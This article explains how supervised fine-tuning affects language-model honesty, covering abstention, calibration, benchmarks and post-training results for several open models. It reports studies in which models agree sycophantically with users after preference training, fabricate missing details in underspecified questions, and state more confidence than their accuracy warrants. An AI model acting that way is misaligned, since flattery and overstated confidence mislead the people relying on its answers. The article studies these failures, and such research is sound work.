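# Why supervised fine-tuning can make language models less honest

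## What supervised fine-tuning changes and how honesty is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate example answers. Developers collect example requests with answers and adjust the model so that it gives each answer a higher probability. SFT teaches chat assistants to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. Several studies have found that it also makes some models less honest. After SFT, a model may state falsehoods more often, show more confidence than its accuracy warrants, or stop admitting when it does not know something. Other studies found the opposite. The results differ partly because the studies used different starting models, comparisons, and ways of counting honest answers.

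### The stages of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This stage produces a base model and supplies most of what the model can later recall about the world.

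A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the name George W. Bush and then continues with the governorship of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. Both models name Bush correctly, but their replies differ in form because of post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model.

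Post-training usually begins with SFT, which developers call instruction tuning when the examples cover a broad mix of requests. A preference stage tends to follow, in which people or another model compare answers and training favours the better one. Some developers train a separate reward model on these comparisons and then use reinforcement learning, while others train directly on the pairs of answers with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Tülu 3* (2024) added a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when an automatic check confirms its answer, for instance in mathematics.

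SFT is a small part of training. For OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pre-training text, compared with 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 examples for reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the base model took about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent training their 32-billion-parameter model.

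The released assistant, or instruct model, has normally gone through all of these stages, so comparing it with its base model measures the effect of SFT together with everything that came after it. To isolate SFT, a researcher needs the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of SFT, but many developers release only the final model. *Represented but misread* (2026) had such checkpoints for three base models, OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The order of the later stages differs between models, with Apertus going through reinforcement learning before DPO and OLMo 2 after it. One variant of OLMo 3, called RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT, which makes it a useful control.

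The base model is also an imperfect baseline. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of base training to prepare the model for later stages. Such a base model has already seen many questions with answers, so comparing models before and after SFT may understate the effect of such text.

Researchers also apply SFT to a finished instruct model to specialise it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts, or MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They either updated all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. An instruct model has usually picked up some habit of declining questions it cannot answer, much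 more than a base model has, and further training can erase that habit.

### The SFT loss

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. For one example with request *x* and answer tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *p* for the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the request and the answer so far. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the example a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

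Suppose the request is "Who was the first president of the USA?" and the example answer is "George Washington", treated here as two tokens. If the model gives "George" a probability of 0.8 and then "Washington" a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27. If the request instead concerns an obscure author and the model gives the right surname a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token alone is 6.9. Training raises the probability of the example answer in both cases, but the training signal is stronger for the obscure surname because the model gave it a much lower probability.

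The loss formula has no term for whether the model could recall the fact before training or whether the answer is true. It also doesn't reward admitting ignorance, so "I don't know" becomes more probable only if the example answers contain it. When an example confidently states a fact the model doesn't know, the loss falls if the model states it confidently too.

SFT does not necessarily harm honesty. Its loss would reward honest behaviour if the example answers matched what the model knows and were "I don't know" everywhere else, and some developers build their training data this way. But people or stronger models usually write the examples, and their knowledge differs from that of the model being trained. Pre-training uses the same kind of loss on documents by countless writers, whereas in SFT the model learns to imitate text presented as the assistant's own reply.

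Lambert describes SFT as updating the model token by token towards one specific answer, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. Preference training can therefore penalize a confident fabrication, provided that whoever compares the answers notices it.

### Honesty, truthfulness and refusal

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) finds two requirements central to competing definitions of honesty. The first is self-knowledge, the model's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not. The second is self-expression, its ability to convey this faithfully in its answers. A model may guess confidently because it lacks self-knowledge, and so has no usable signal that it is guessing, or because it has that signal but does not express it. These two failures look alike in the model's answers, and much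 of the argument about SFT concerns which of them it causes.

Truthfulness differs from honesty because it depends on whether the model's statements match the world, regardless of what the model knows. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the question about the first president. If a model's training texts all named Abraham Lincoln, the answer "Lincoln" would be honest but wrong, because it matches what the model learned. A model that never learned the fact might guess "George Washington", a name that often appears near the word "president". If it states that guess flatly, it is truthful but not honest, because it presents a guess as knowledge.

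A training run can therefore move honesty and truthfulness in opposite directions. A model that guesses more often, and is sometimes right, gives more correct answers but becomes less honest. Yang and colleagues use the same distinction to divide hallucinations into two kinds. Some repeat a falsehood the model learned. Others depart from what it learned, or are made up where it learned nothing. The second kind are the ones that training for honesty might remove without adding outside knowledge.

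Abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, also differs from refusing a harmful request. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may well have the information. Yang and colleagues point out that people decide what counts as harmful, while what counts as unknown depends on the particular model. Automatic scoring can confuse abstentions with refusals, since "I apologize, but I'm not able to" can open either kind of reply.

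### Measures of correctness

The simplest measure is accuracy on closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or a search engine. Evaluators usually check whether the reference answer appears in the reply. This misses correct answers that are worded differently, so Yang and colleagues had a second language model compare the reply with the reference answer. A more basic problem with using accuracy to measure honesty is that a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. A model that starts saying "I don't know" instead of fabricating answers therefore becomes more honest without becoming more accurate.

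Long answers need another approach because a single answer, such as a biography, can contain both true and false claims. Evaluators split the answer into separate claims, check each against a reference such as Wikipedia, and report the share that the reference supports, as in the FActScore metric (Min et al., 2023). If a biography makes 20 claims and the reference supports 15, the score is 75%. A model can raise its score by writing less and keeping to safe generalities, so it helps to report the number of claims as well.

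### Measures of abstention

To measure abstention, researchers mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones and count how often the model declines each kind. The F1 score treats unanswerable questions as the cases to detect. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

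$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The refusal gap is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report it as Refusal Δ in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*.

Take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and three models:

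| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Precision | Recall | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains selectively | 60 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 50 points |
| Rarely abstains | 20 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 18 points |
| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 points |

The model that always abstains is useless, yet its F1 is almost as high as the selective model's and twice that of the model that rarely abstains. F1 alone can therefore overrate a model that has learned only to decline, while the refusal gap clearly distinguishes it from a selective one.

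This happened when Shi and colleagues mixed some "I don't know" examples into fine-tuning on HotpotQA. On one test set, where half the questions were unanswerable, the resulting model had an F1 of 67.05% and a refusal gap of only 2.28 points, almost the same as the always-abstaining model in the table.

The F1 that a model earns by always abstaining also depends on the mix of questions. If a share *u* of them is unanswerable, the F1 is 2*u*/(1 + *u*), which is 0.67 for an even split but only 0.47 when 31% are unanswerable. This makes F1 scores from different test sets hard to compare. The refusal gap doesn't depend on the mix, but it doesn't show how often a model abstains on answerable questions. A model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions and 40% of answerable ones has the same gap as a model that abstains on 50% and 0%, so both rates should be reported with the gap.

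All of these numbers depend on recognising abstentions. Liu and colleagues searched replies for keywords of abstention, apology or denial. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how closely a reply resembles reference sentences that express uncertainty. They drew those sentences only from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, and acknowledge that other models may express uncertainty differently. This could distort comparisons across SFT, because the measure may miss a base model's unusually worded doubts but count a tuned model's stock phrases.

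### Measures of confidence

A third group of measures deals with degrees of confidence, since most answers are neither certain nor pure guesses. A confidence score can come from the probabilities the model gives to its answer tokens, or from asking it for a number. A model is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

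Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*B*_m is the set of answers in bin *m*, *M* is the number of bins, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. The best value is zero. The ECE depends somewhat on the width of the bins.

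AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.55, so its confidence hardly helps a user decide which answers to trust.

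A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and poorly on the other. If the same model attached 65% confidence to all 200 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 130 of the 200 are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still overstate its confidence in every one. Researchers also use AUROC to score probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a question is answerable.

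Yang and colleagues caution that good calibration does not by itself make a model honest, because calibration compares a model's confidence with the facts. The model that learned about President Lincoln is confident and wrong, which counts against its calibration even though it faithfully reports what it learned.

### What the test sets ask

Four test sets recur in this research.

- SelfAware, by Yin and colleagues, combines 1,032 questions without a settled answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, with 2,337 ordinary factual questions.
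- Known-Unknown Questions, by Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, has 3,437 questions that crowdworkers wrote to be unanswerable, about the future, unsolved problems or hypothetical histories for example, and 3,447 answerable ones.
- FalseQA, by Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, pairs 2,365 questions that rest on a false premise, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", with lightly edited versions whose premise is true.
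- UnknownBench, by Liu and colleagues, joins FalseQA to template questions about invented animals, medicines or countries and to real search queries in which an invented word replaces a noun, each with answerable counterparts.

FalseQA is thus a test set in its own right and a third of UnknownBench, and results on the two are not independent evidence.

Researchers who use these datasets do not always report results for both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and a model that always abstains would score 100% on that measure.

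A larger problem is that most of the unanswerable questions in these sets have no answer for anyone, such as which stock will do best over the next ten years or where an imaginary animal lives. Honesty concerns the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, which include many questions an encyclopedia can answer. A model could learn to recognise questions about the future or matters of taste by their wording and still invent a birth date when asked for one it has not learned. FalseQA, which uses questions with false premises, is even further from measuring honesty because it tests whether a model applies a fact it often already has. Hu and colleagues found that large models that compared the size of tigers' eggs with that of chickens' eggs mostly replied correctly when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs.

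The answerable half has the opposite problem, because it includes many questions that models can't answer. Yin and colleagues drew these questions from datasets that can be answered from Wikipedia, assuming that models have learned Wikipedia. In their closed-book test, GPT-4 answered 42.64% of such questions correctly, on a small sample, and text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, answered 10.61%. Newer open models also have large gaps in their knowledge. None of the ten models that Ettinger and colleagues compared in late 2025 scored above 37.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many little-known subjects. A model that honestly abstains when it doesn't know the answer to a question labeled answerable loses points on both F1 and the refusal gap.

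The remedy is to sort the questions separately for each model. Yang and colleagues take one answer to each test question from the model before training and one after, and they use the earlier answer to decide whether the model could already answer the question. They sample ten answers per question only to label training examples, where a question counts as known if at least one of the ten is correct. Their prudence score is the share of abstentions among questions the model could not answer before and still does not get right. Their over-conservativeness score measures over-refusal as the share of abstentions among questions the model used to answer correctly. Their honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. It works like the refusal gap on a different scale, where a model that always abstains and one that never does both get 50%, but it groups questions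 by what the model itself could answer before training.

Sorting questions into known and unknown for each model requires someone to decide when a model counts as knowing an answer. A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and so may one correct answer in ten. A model may also answer a question correctly and then fail a paraphrase of it. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the question counts as known under a threshold of one correct answer in ten, but unknown under a threshold of nine in ten. The same confident reply is therefore counted as honest under the first threshold and dishonest under the second.

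## How honest models are before and after instruction tuning

In published tests, SFT makes some models less honest, but not all. On the broadest available test of abstention, SFT left an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as likely to abstain as its base model and made the 70-billion-parameter version more likely to abstain. The clearest declines in honesty appear on questions that omit information needed for an answer, and in finished instruct models that developers fine-tuned again. There is less evidence on truthfulness because the two open projects with the most detailed scores do not include the base model in their comparisons.

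### Truthfulness and factual recall

Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are useful here because the Allen Institute scored and released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. *Tülu 3* gives results on two relevant tests, TruthfulQA and PopQA. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. In the version the Tülu team used, the model doesn't write an answer. Its score is the share of probability it gives to the true answers, out of the total it gives to a list of true and false ones. PopQA is the set of closed-book factual questions. Ettinger and colleagues used PopQA but not TruthfulQA for OLMo 3.

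| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B | PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
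| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

After SFT, the 8B Tülu model gave less than half its probability to true answers on TruthfulQA. DPO raised the score by 9.3 points at 8B and 12.2 points at 70B, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta built from the same base models, scored 55.1 at 8B and 66.8 at 70B, close to the final Tülu models. Comparing only the base and finished models would therefore not reveal the low scores after SFT. Without a score for the base model, though, we can't tell whether SFT lowered truthfulness or raised it a little.

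The Tülu models' PopQA scores moved by at most 2.3 points while TruthfulQA rose by about ten, so DPO probably changed which answers the models favoured more than what they could recall. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took parts of the 8B SFT checkpoint's internal state as it processed a true statement and inserted them as it processed a false one, to find which parts changed whether it judged the statement true. The important locations were almost the same as in the base model, with correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. However, the statements were simple, covering topics such as cities and the sizes of numbers, and finding a fact in the same place doesn't guarantee that the model will state it when asked.

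PopQA scores changed more in OLMo 3. DPO raised the score by about 4 to 5 points in all four versions, and reinforcement learning lowered it in all four by 1.0 to 6.6 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain these changes, since Ettinger and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.16 points between repeated runs. When they extended reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its mathematics scores improved but its PopQA score fell by another point, to 30.9.

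OLMo 3 also provides something close to a before-and-after measurement of SFT. To build the Instruct models, the team took the Think models right after SFT and gave them a second round of SFT on direct answers. PopQA scores fell from 20.8 to 16.5 at 7B and from 33.1 to 23.7 at 32B. The second round may have damaged recall, but part of the drop may also come from the Instruct models answering without first writing out their reasoning, as the Think models do.

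The SimpleQA scores in the same tables don't measure recall, because the models could search the web. The final 7B Instruct model answered 79.2% of these questions with search and 3.3% from memory.

PopQA counts "I don't know" as an error, so a falling score does not by itself mean that a model fabricates more. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checks long answers from the 7B Instruct checkpoints claim by claim. DPO increased the number of both supported claims and refusals. Reinforcement learning then increased the share of claims that were supported, while the PopQA score fell by 6.6 points. The final model is therefore the most reliable of the three checkpoints on long answers, although it is the worst at short factual questions.

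The same study shows how much the SFT data matters. The researchers fine-tuned the OLMo 3 7B base model on answers they had rewritten to match what the base model could recall. The fine-tuned model had a higher share of supported claims than any of the Allen Institute's checkpoints, including those that had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning, and it made a similar number of supported claims.

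The sequence of stages doesn't determine the outcome either. Like OLMo 3, OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), but its final 7B version scored 25.5 on PopQA in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, 11 points more than OLMo 3 Instruct 7B.

Preference training does not improve every aspect of honesty. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave in to users by agreeing with them more than twice as often after DPO as after SFT, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. The rate rose more when the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model than when a GPT model had judged the answers.

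### Abstention from the base model onwards

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the Llama 3.1 base models at 8B and 70B and the Tülu 3 checkpoints built on them, which isolates the effect of SFT. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others leave out necessary details, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram.

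Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply towards abstention recall if it admits ignorance, asks for the missing detail, corrects a false premise or clearly expresses uncertainty. The table gives average scores in percent, with accuracy measured on answerable questions.

| Model | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
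| Tülu 3 after SFT | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| Tülu 3 final | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70 | 66 | 74 | 64 |

SFT raised the 8B model's accuracy by 23 points but barely changed its abstention recall, which measures how often a model declines the questions it should not answer. It raised the 70B model's accuracy by 20 points and its abstention recall by 8. Neither result supports a general claim that SFT teaches a model to answer everything.

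The averages also hide differences between kinds of question. SFT improved recall for most kinds but sharply reduced it for questions with missing context, which make up 12 of the 20 datasets. A model that fails on these often invents the missing detail and solves the resulting problem. This is fabrication, even though it is not caused by a gap in the model's knowledge of the world.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained too few examples of this kind. The Tülu 3 data fits their explanation. About 36% of its 939,344 prompts are mathematics problems with worked solutions, so the model was trained on several hundred thousand examples where the right response was to solve the problem. Only 10,983 prompts, a little over 1%, come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Changing this balance and retraining would test the explanation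 directly.

Some of the Tülu models' gains on AbstentionBench may reflect training on similar questions more than a general ability to recognise when an answer is impossible. The benchmark includes CoCoNot questions about unknown facts, false premises and matters of opinion, and the models were trained on the same types of question from CoCoNot. FalseQA, another of the benchmark's 20 datasets, is a source for UltraFeedback, which supplied some of the Tülu team's DPO prompts. The team removed overlaps with its own tests, but AbstentionBench appeared later, so its questions may still overlap with the training data.

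The base-model scores also call for some caution because a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged which replies were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but those labels were for replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which look different from a base model's. A base model may drift off topic or continue with several alternatives, which the judge could mistake for uncertainty. The judge's instructions also stated whether the question called for abstention, which could influence borderline decisions. An error of a few points in the base scores could turn the 8B model's one-point fall after SFT into a gain or a larger loss.

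Excessive abstention is less of a concern. Most of the leading models in the study had precision close to 100% on most datasets, so they rarely declined questions they should have answered. The Tülu models were an exception on questions about recent events, where their precision fell during post-training.

Meta's own instruct models show that the training recipe can make a large difference. From the same 8B base model, Meta's repeated rounds of SFT and DPO raised abstention recall by 22 points, while the full Tülu recipe raised it by 7. At 70B, the two recipes' final scores were within 2 points of each other. Meta's scores cover only the finished models, so they don't show how much SFT contributed.

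### Earlier comparisons on unanswerable questions

Two studies from 2023 had already found that tuned models do better than base models. Yin and colleagues used SelfAware to compare GPT-3 with OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, two early assistants built from LLaMA by SFT alone. In both comparisons, the tuned models were better at recognising unanswerable questions. Liu and colleagues used UnknownBench and found only a marginal benefit from instruction tuning and later alignment training. Most models still did not consistently decline questions about invented things.

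The Alpaca and Vicuna results matter most here because neither model had a preference stage after SFT. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that copied ChatGPT's usual way of declining would score well even if it had become no better at judging what it knew. Yin and colleagues took their reference sentences for uncertainty from OpenAI's models, and Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Still, the results count against the idea that SFT necessarily removes abstention. SFT can teach a model to admit ignorance if the example answers include such admissions.

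These models are now several generations old. *Abstain-R1* reports SelfAware results for newer models, but it covers only the instruct versions, so the results can't be compared with those of the base models. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 71.2% of the unanswerable questions and the 32B version declined 62.7%, so size alone does not ensure that an instruct model will abstain. Size also made little difference on AbstentionBench, where Llama 3.1 Instruct had an average recall of 66% at 8B, 64% at 70B and 68% at 405B.

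### Why the choice of baseline matters

Base models sometimes abstain before any instruction tuning, so SFT can reduce how often they do. By AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention, the Llama base models abstained on 44% and 49% of the questions that called for it. They learned to do this from text in which people express doubt, correct each other and ask for details.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. After SFT, the Tülu 3 8B model had an abstention recall of 43%, almost the same as its base model's 44% but 23 points below the 66% of Meta's instruct model. Both comparisons are correct. The first measures whether SFT removed something that pre-training had supplied, and the second measures how well one set of training data teaches abstention compared with another.

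The second question becomes urgent when a company fine-tunes an instruct model. The new examples may do nothing to maintain the model's tendency to decline questions. If its recall fell from 66% to 44%, users would see a serious loss of honesty, even though the model would only have returned to the base model's level. Studies that start with an instruct model can therefore find a larger drop in honesty than studies that start with a base model, and the two sets of results should not be combined into a single estimate of SFT's effect.

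### Fine-tuning an instruct model to reason

Reasoning models provide the largest measured losses. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruct models from which they were made:

| Instruct model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

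Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, but abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 points. It also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to excel. In these subjects, the models often supplied a missing number or condition and then gave a definite answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers during training encourages models to commit to an answer. They point to the final stage of Tülu 3, where reinforcement learning reduced recall by 2 points at 8B and 1 point at 70B. Rewards during the models' own training can't fully explain the much larger losses in the table, because both of these reasoning models learned through SFT, by imitating reasoning that other models wrote. s1.1 learned from only about 1,000 examples. The models that wrote the examples may have learned to commit to answers through rewards, but imitation was enough to pass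 on the habit.

The test procedure may account for part of the fall. The researchers allowed each reasoning model 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then inserted words announcing a final answer. Those words might have led a model to give a definite answer when it would otherwise have asked for the missing information. The researchers also varied the limit for s1.1 between 512 and 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made the model more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and became worse on another.

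More recent models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models from six families with their instruct versions on two benchmarks. The reasoning models abstained less reliably, and they spent at least as many tokens on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to two models. Since the comparison was with instruct models, it doesn't establish that reasoning models abstain less than base models do.

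The loss is at least partly reversible without more training. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain, recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. A measured fall in abstention therefore depends on the evaluator's instructions, which need to be the same before and after SFT for a fair comparison.

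### Specialist models in law and medicine

Two studies often cited as evidence that specialist fine-tuning harms honesty do not test that claim. One of them, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024), asked general-purpose chat models about United States federal court cases and found that they frequently invented answers. The models had no special legal fine-tuning, so the study does not measure how such training affects honesty.

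Kim and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models with medical ones in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* and found that the medical models hallucinated more. But the models also differed in size and original training, and the study did not follow one model through medical fine-tuning. The medical models might have done worse because they started from weaker base models.

Models can be poor at abstaining on medical questions even without medical fine-tuning. In AbstentionBench, abstention recall for models without specialist training fell to almost zero on MediQ, a set of clinical questions with missing patient details. A medical model that fails on MediQ may have had this weakness before it was fine-tuned.

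A sound test would compare one model's scores before and after specialist SFT, using the same questions and instructions. It would also include a second copy fine-tuned on a similar amount of non-specialist data, since any further SFT might make an instruct model less likely to abstain. Shi and colleagues' experiments with MedMCQA and HotpotQA use much of this design.

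## How instruction tuning changes a model's confidence

Instruct models usually put more probability on their chosen answers than the base models they came from, but their accuracy doesn't rise enough to justify it. Most comparisons show this, although one study of Qwen3 models found the opposite. It is less clear how much of the change comes from SFT, because most studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, and the few that measure the training stages separately report conflicting results.

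### Three kinds of confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer tokens. On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the letter B a probability of 0.8 has 80% confidence in B. This works less well for free text, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

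Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids that problem. The evaluator asks the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues drew 50 replies per question in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). If 35 of the 50 replies name Paris, the model's confidence is 70%. The evaluator then measures calibration by comparing this share with how often the most common answer is right.

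The evaluator can also ask the model how sure it is, and the model gives a percentage or picks a phrase such as "somewhat high".

Calibration can drop on one measure without dropping on another. A model may give a name a probability of 0.6 and still write that it is 95% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the generated text. Stated confidence can therefore mislead a reader directly, while poor token probabilities mostly harm software that uses them to decide which answers to withhold or check.

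### Token probabilities in six pairs of models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six base models and their instruct versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. They ran each instruct model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant turns.

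| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | ECE, instruct with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
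| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise these results as a 3.7% gain in accuracy, a 13.1% increase in calibration error, and a further 2.74% increase from the chat template. All three figures are percentage points, not relative changes. The average ECE roughly tripled, from 0.062 to 0.193, and reached 0.220 with the template.

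The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B, and the two Gemma models account for more than half of the average increase. In all three families, calibration worsened more in the smaller model. The chat template raised ECE for every model. On average it added much less than the training did, although the two effects were similar in size for the two Llama models. Even without the template, all six instruct models were worse calibrated than their base models, so the format alone can't explain their overconfidence.

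*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, at every size and with three ways of estimating confidence. This conflicts with the table above, which shows large losses for two models from the same family. Both studies used finished instruct models, so the training stage doesn't explain the disagreement, but the choice of questions or prompts might. That is a reason not to treat any single ECE as a fixed property of a model.

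### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat template affects confidence in another way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruct models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a stated percentage, and as a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

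Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. On average, confidence was 15.8 points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points higher by the stated percentage and 26.8 points higher by the phrases. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261, respectively. The effect varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 70B the stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points. GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, also showed increases on all three measures, of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

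Only one of the four options on a multiple-choice question can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when each option was placed separately in the assistant's turn. It averaged between about 135% and 243% when they were placed in the user's turn, which is still far too high.

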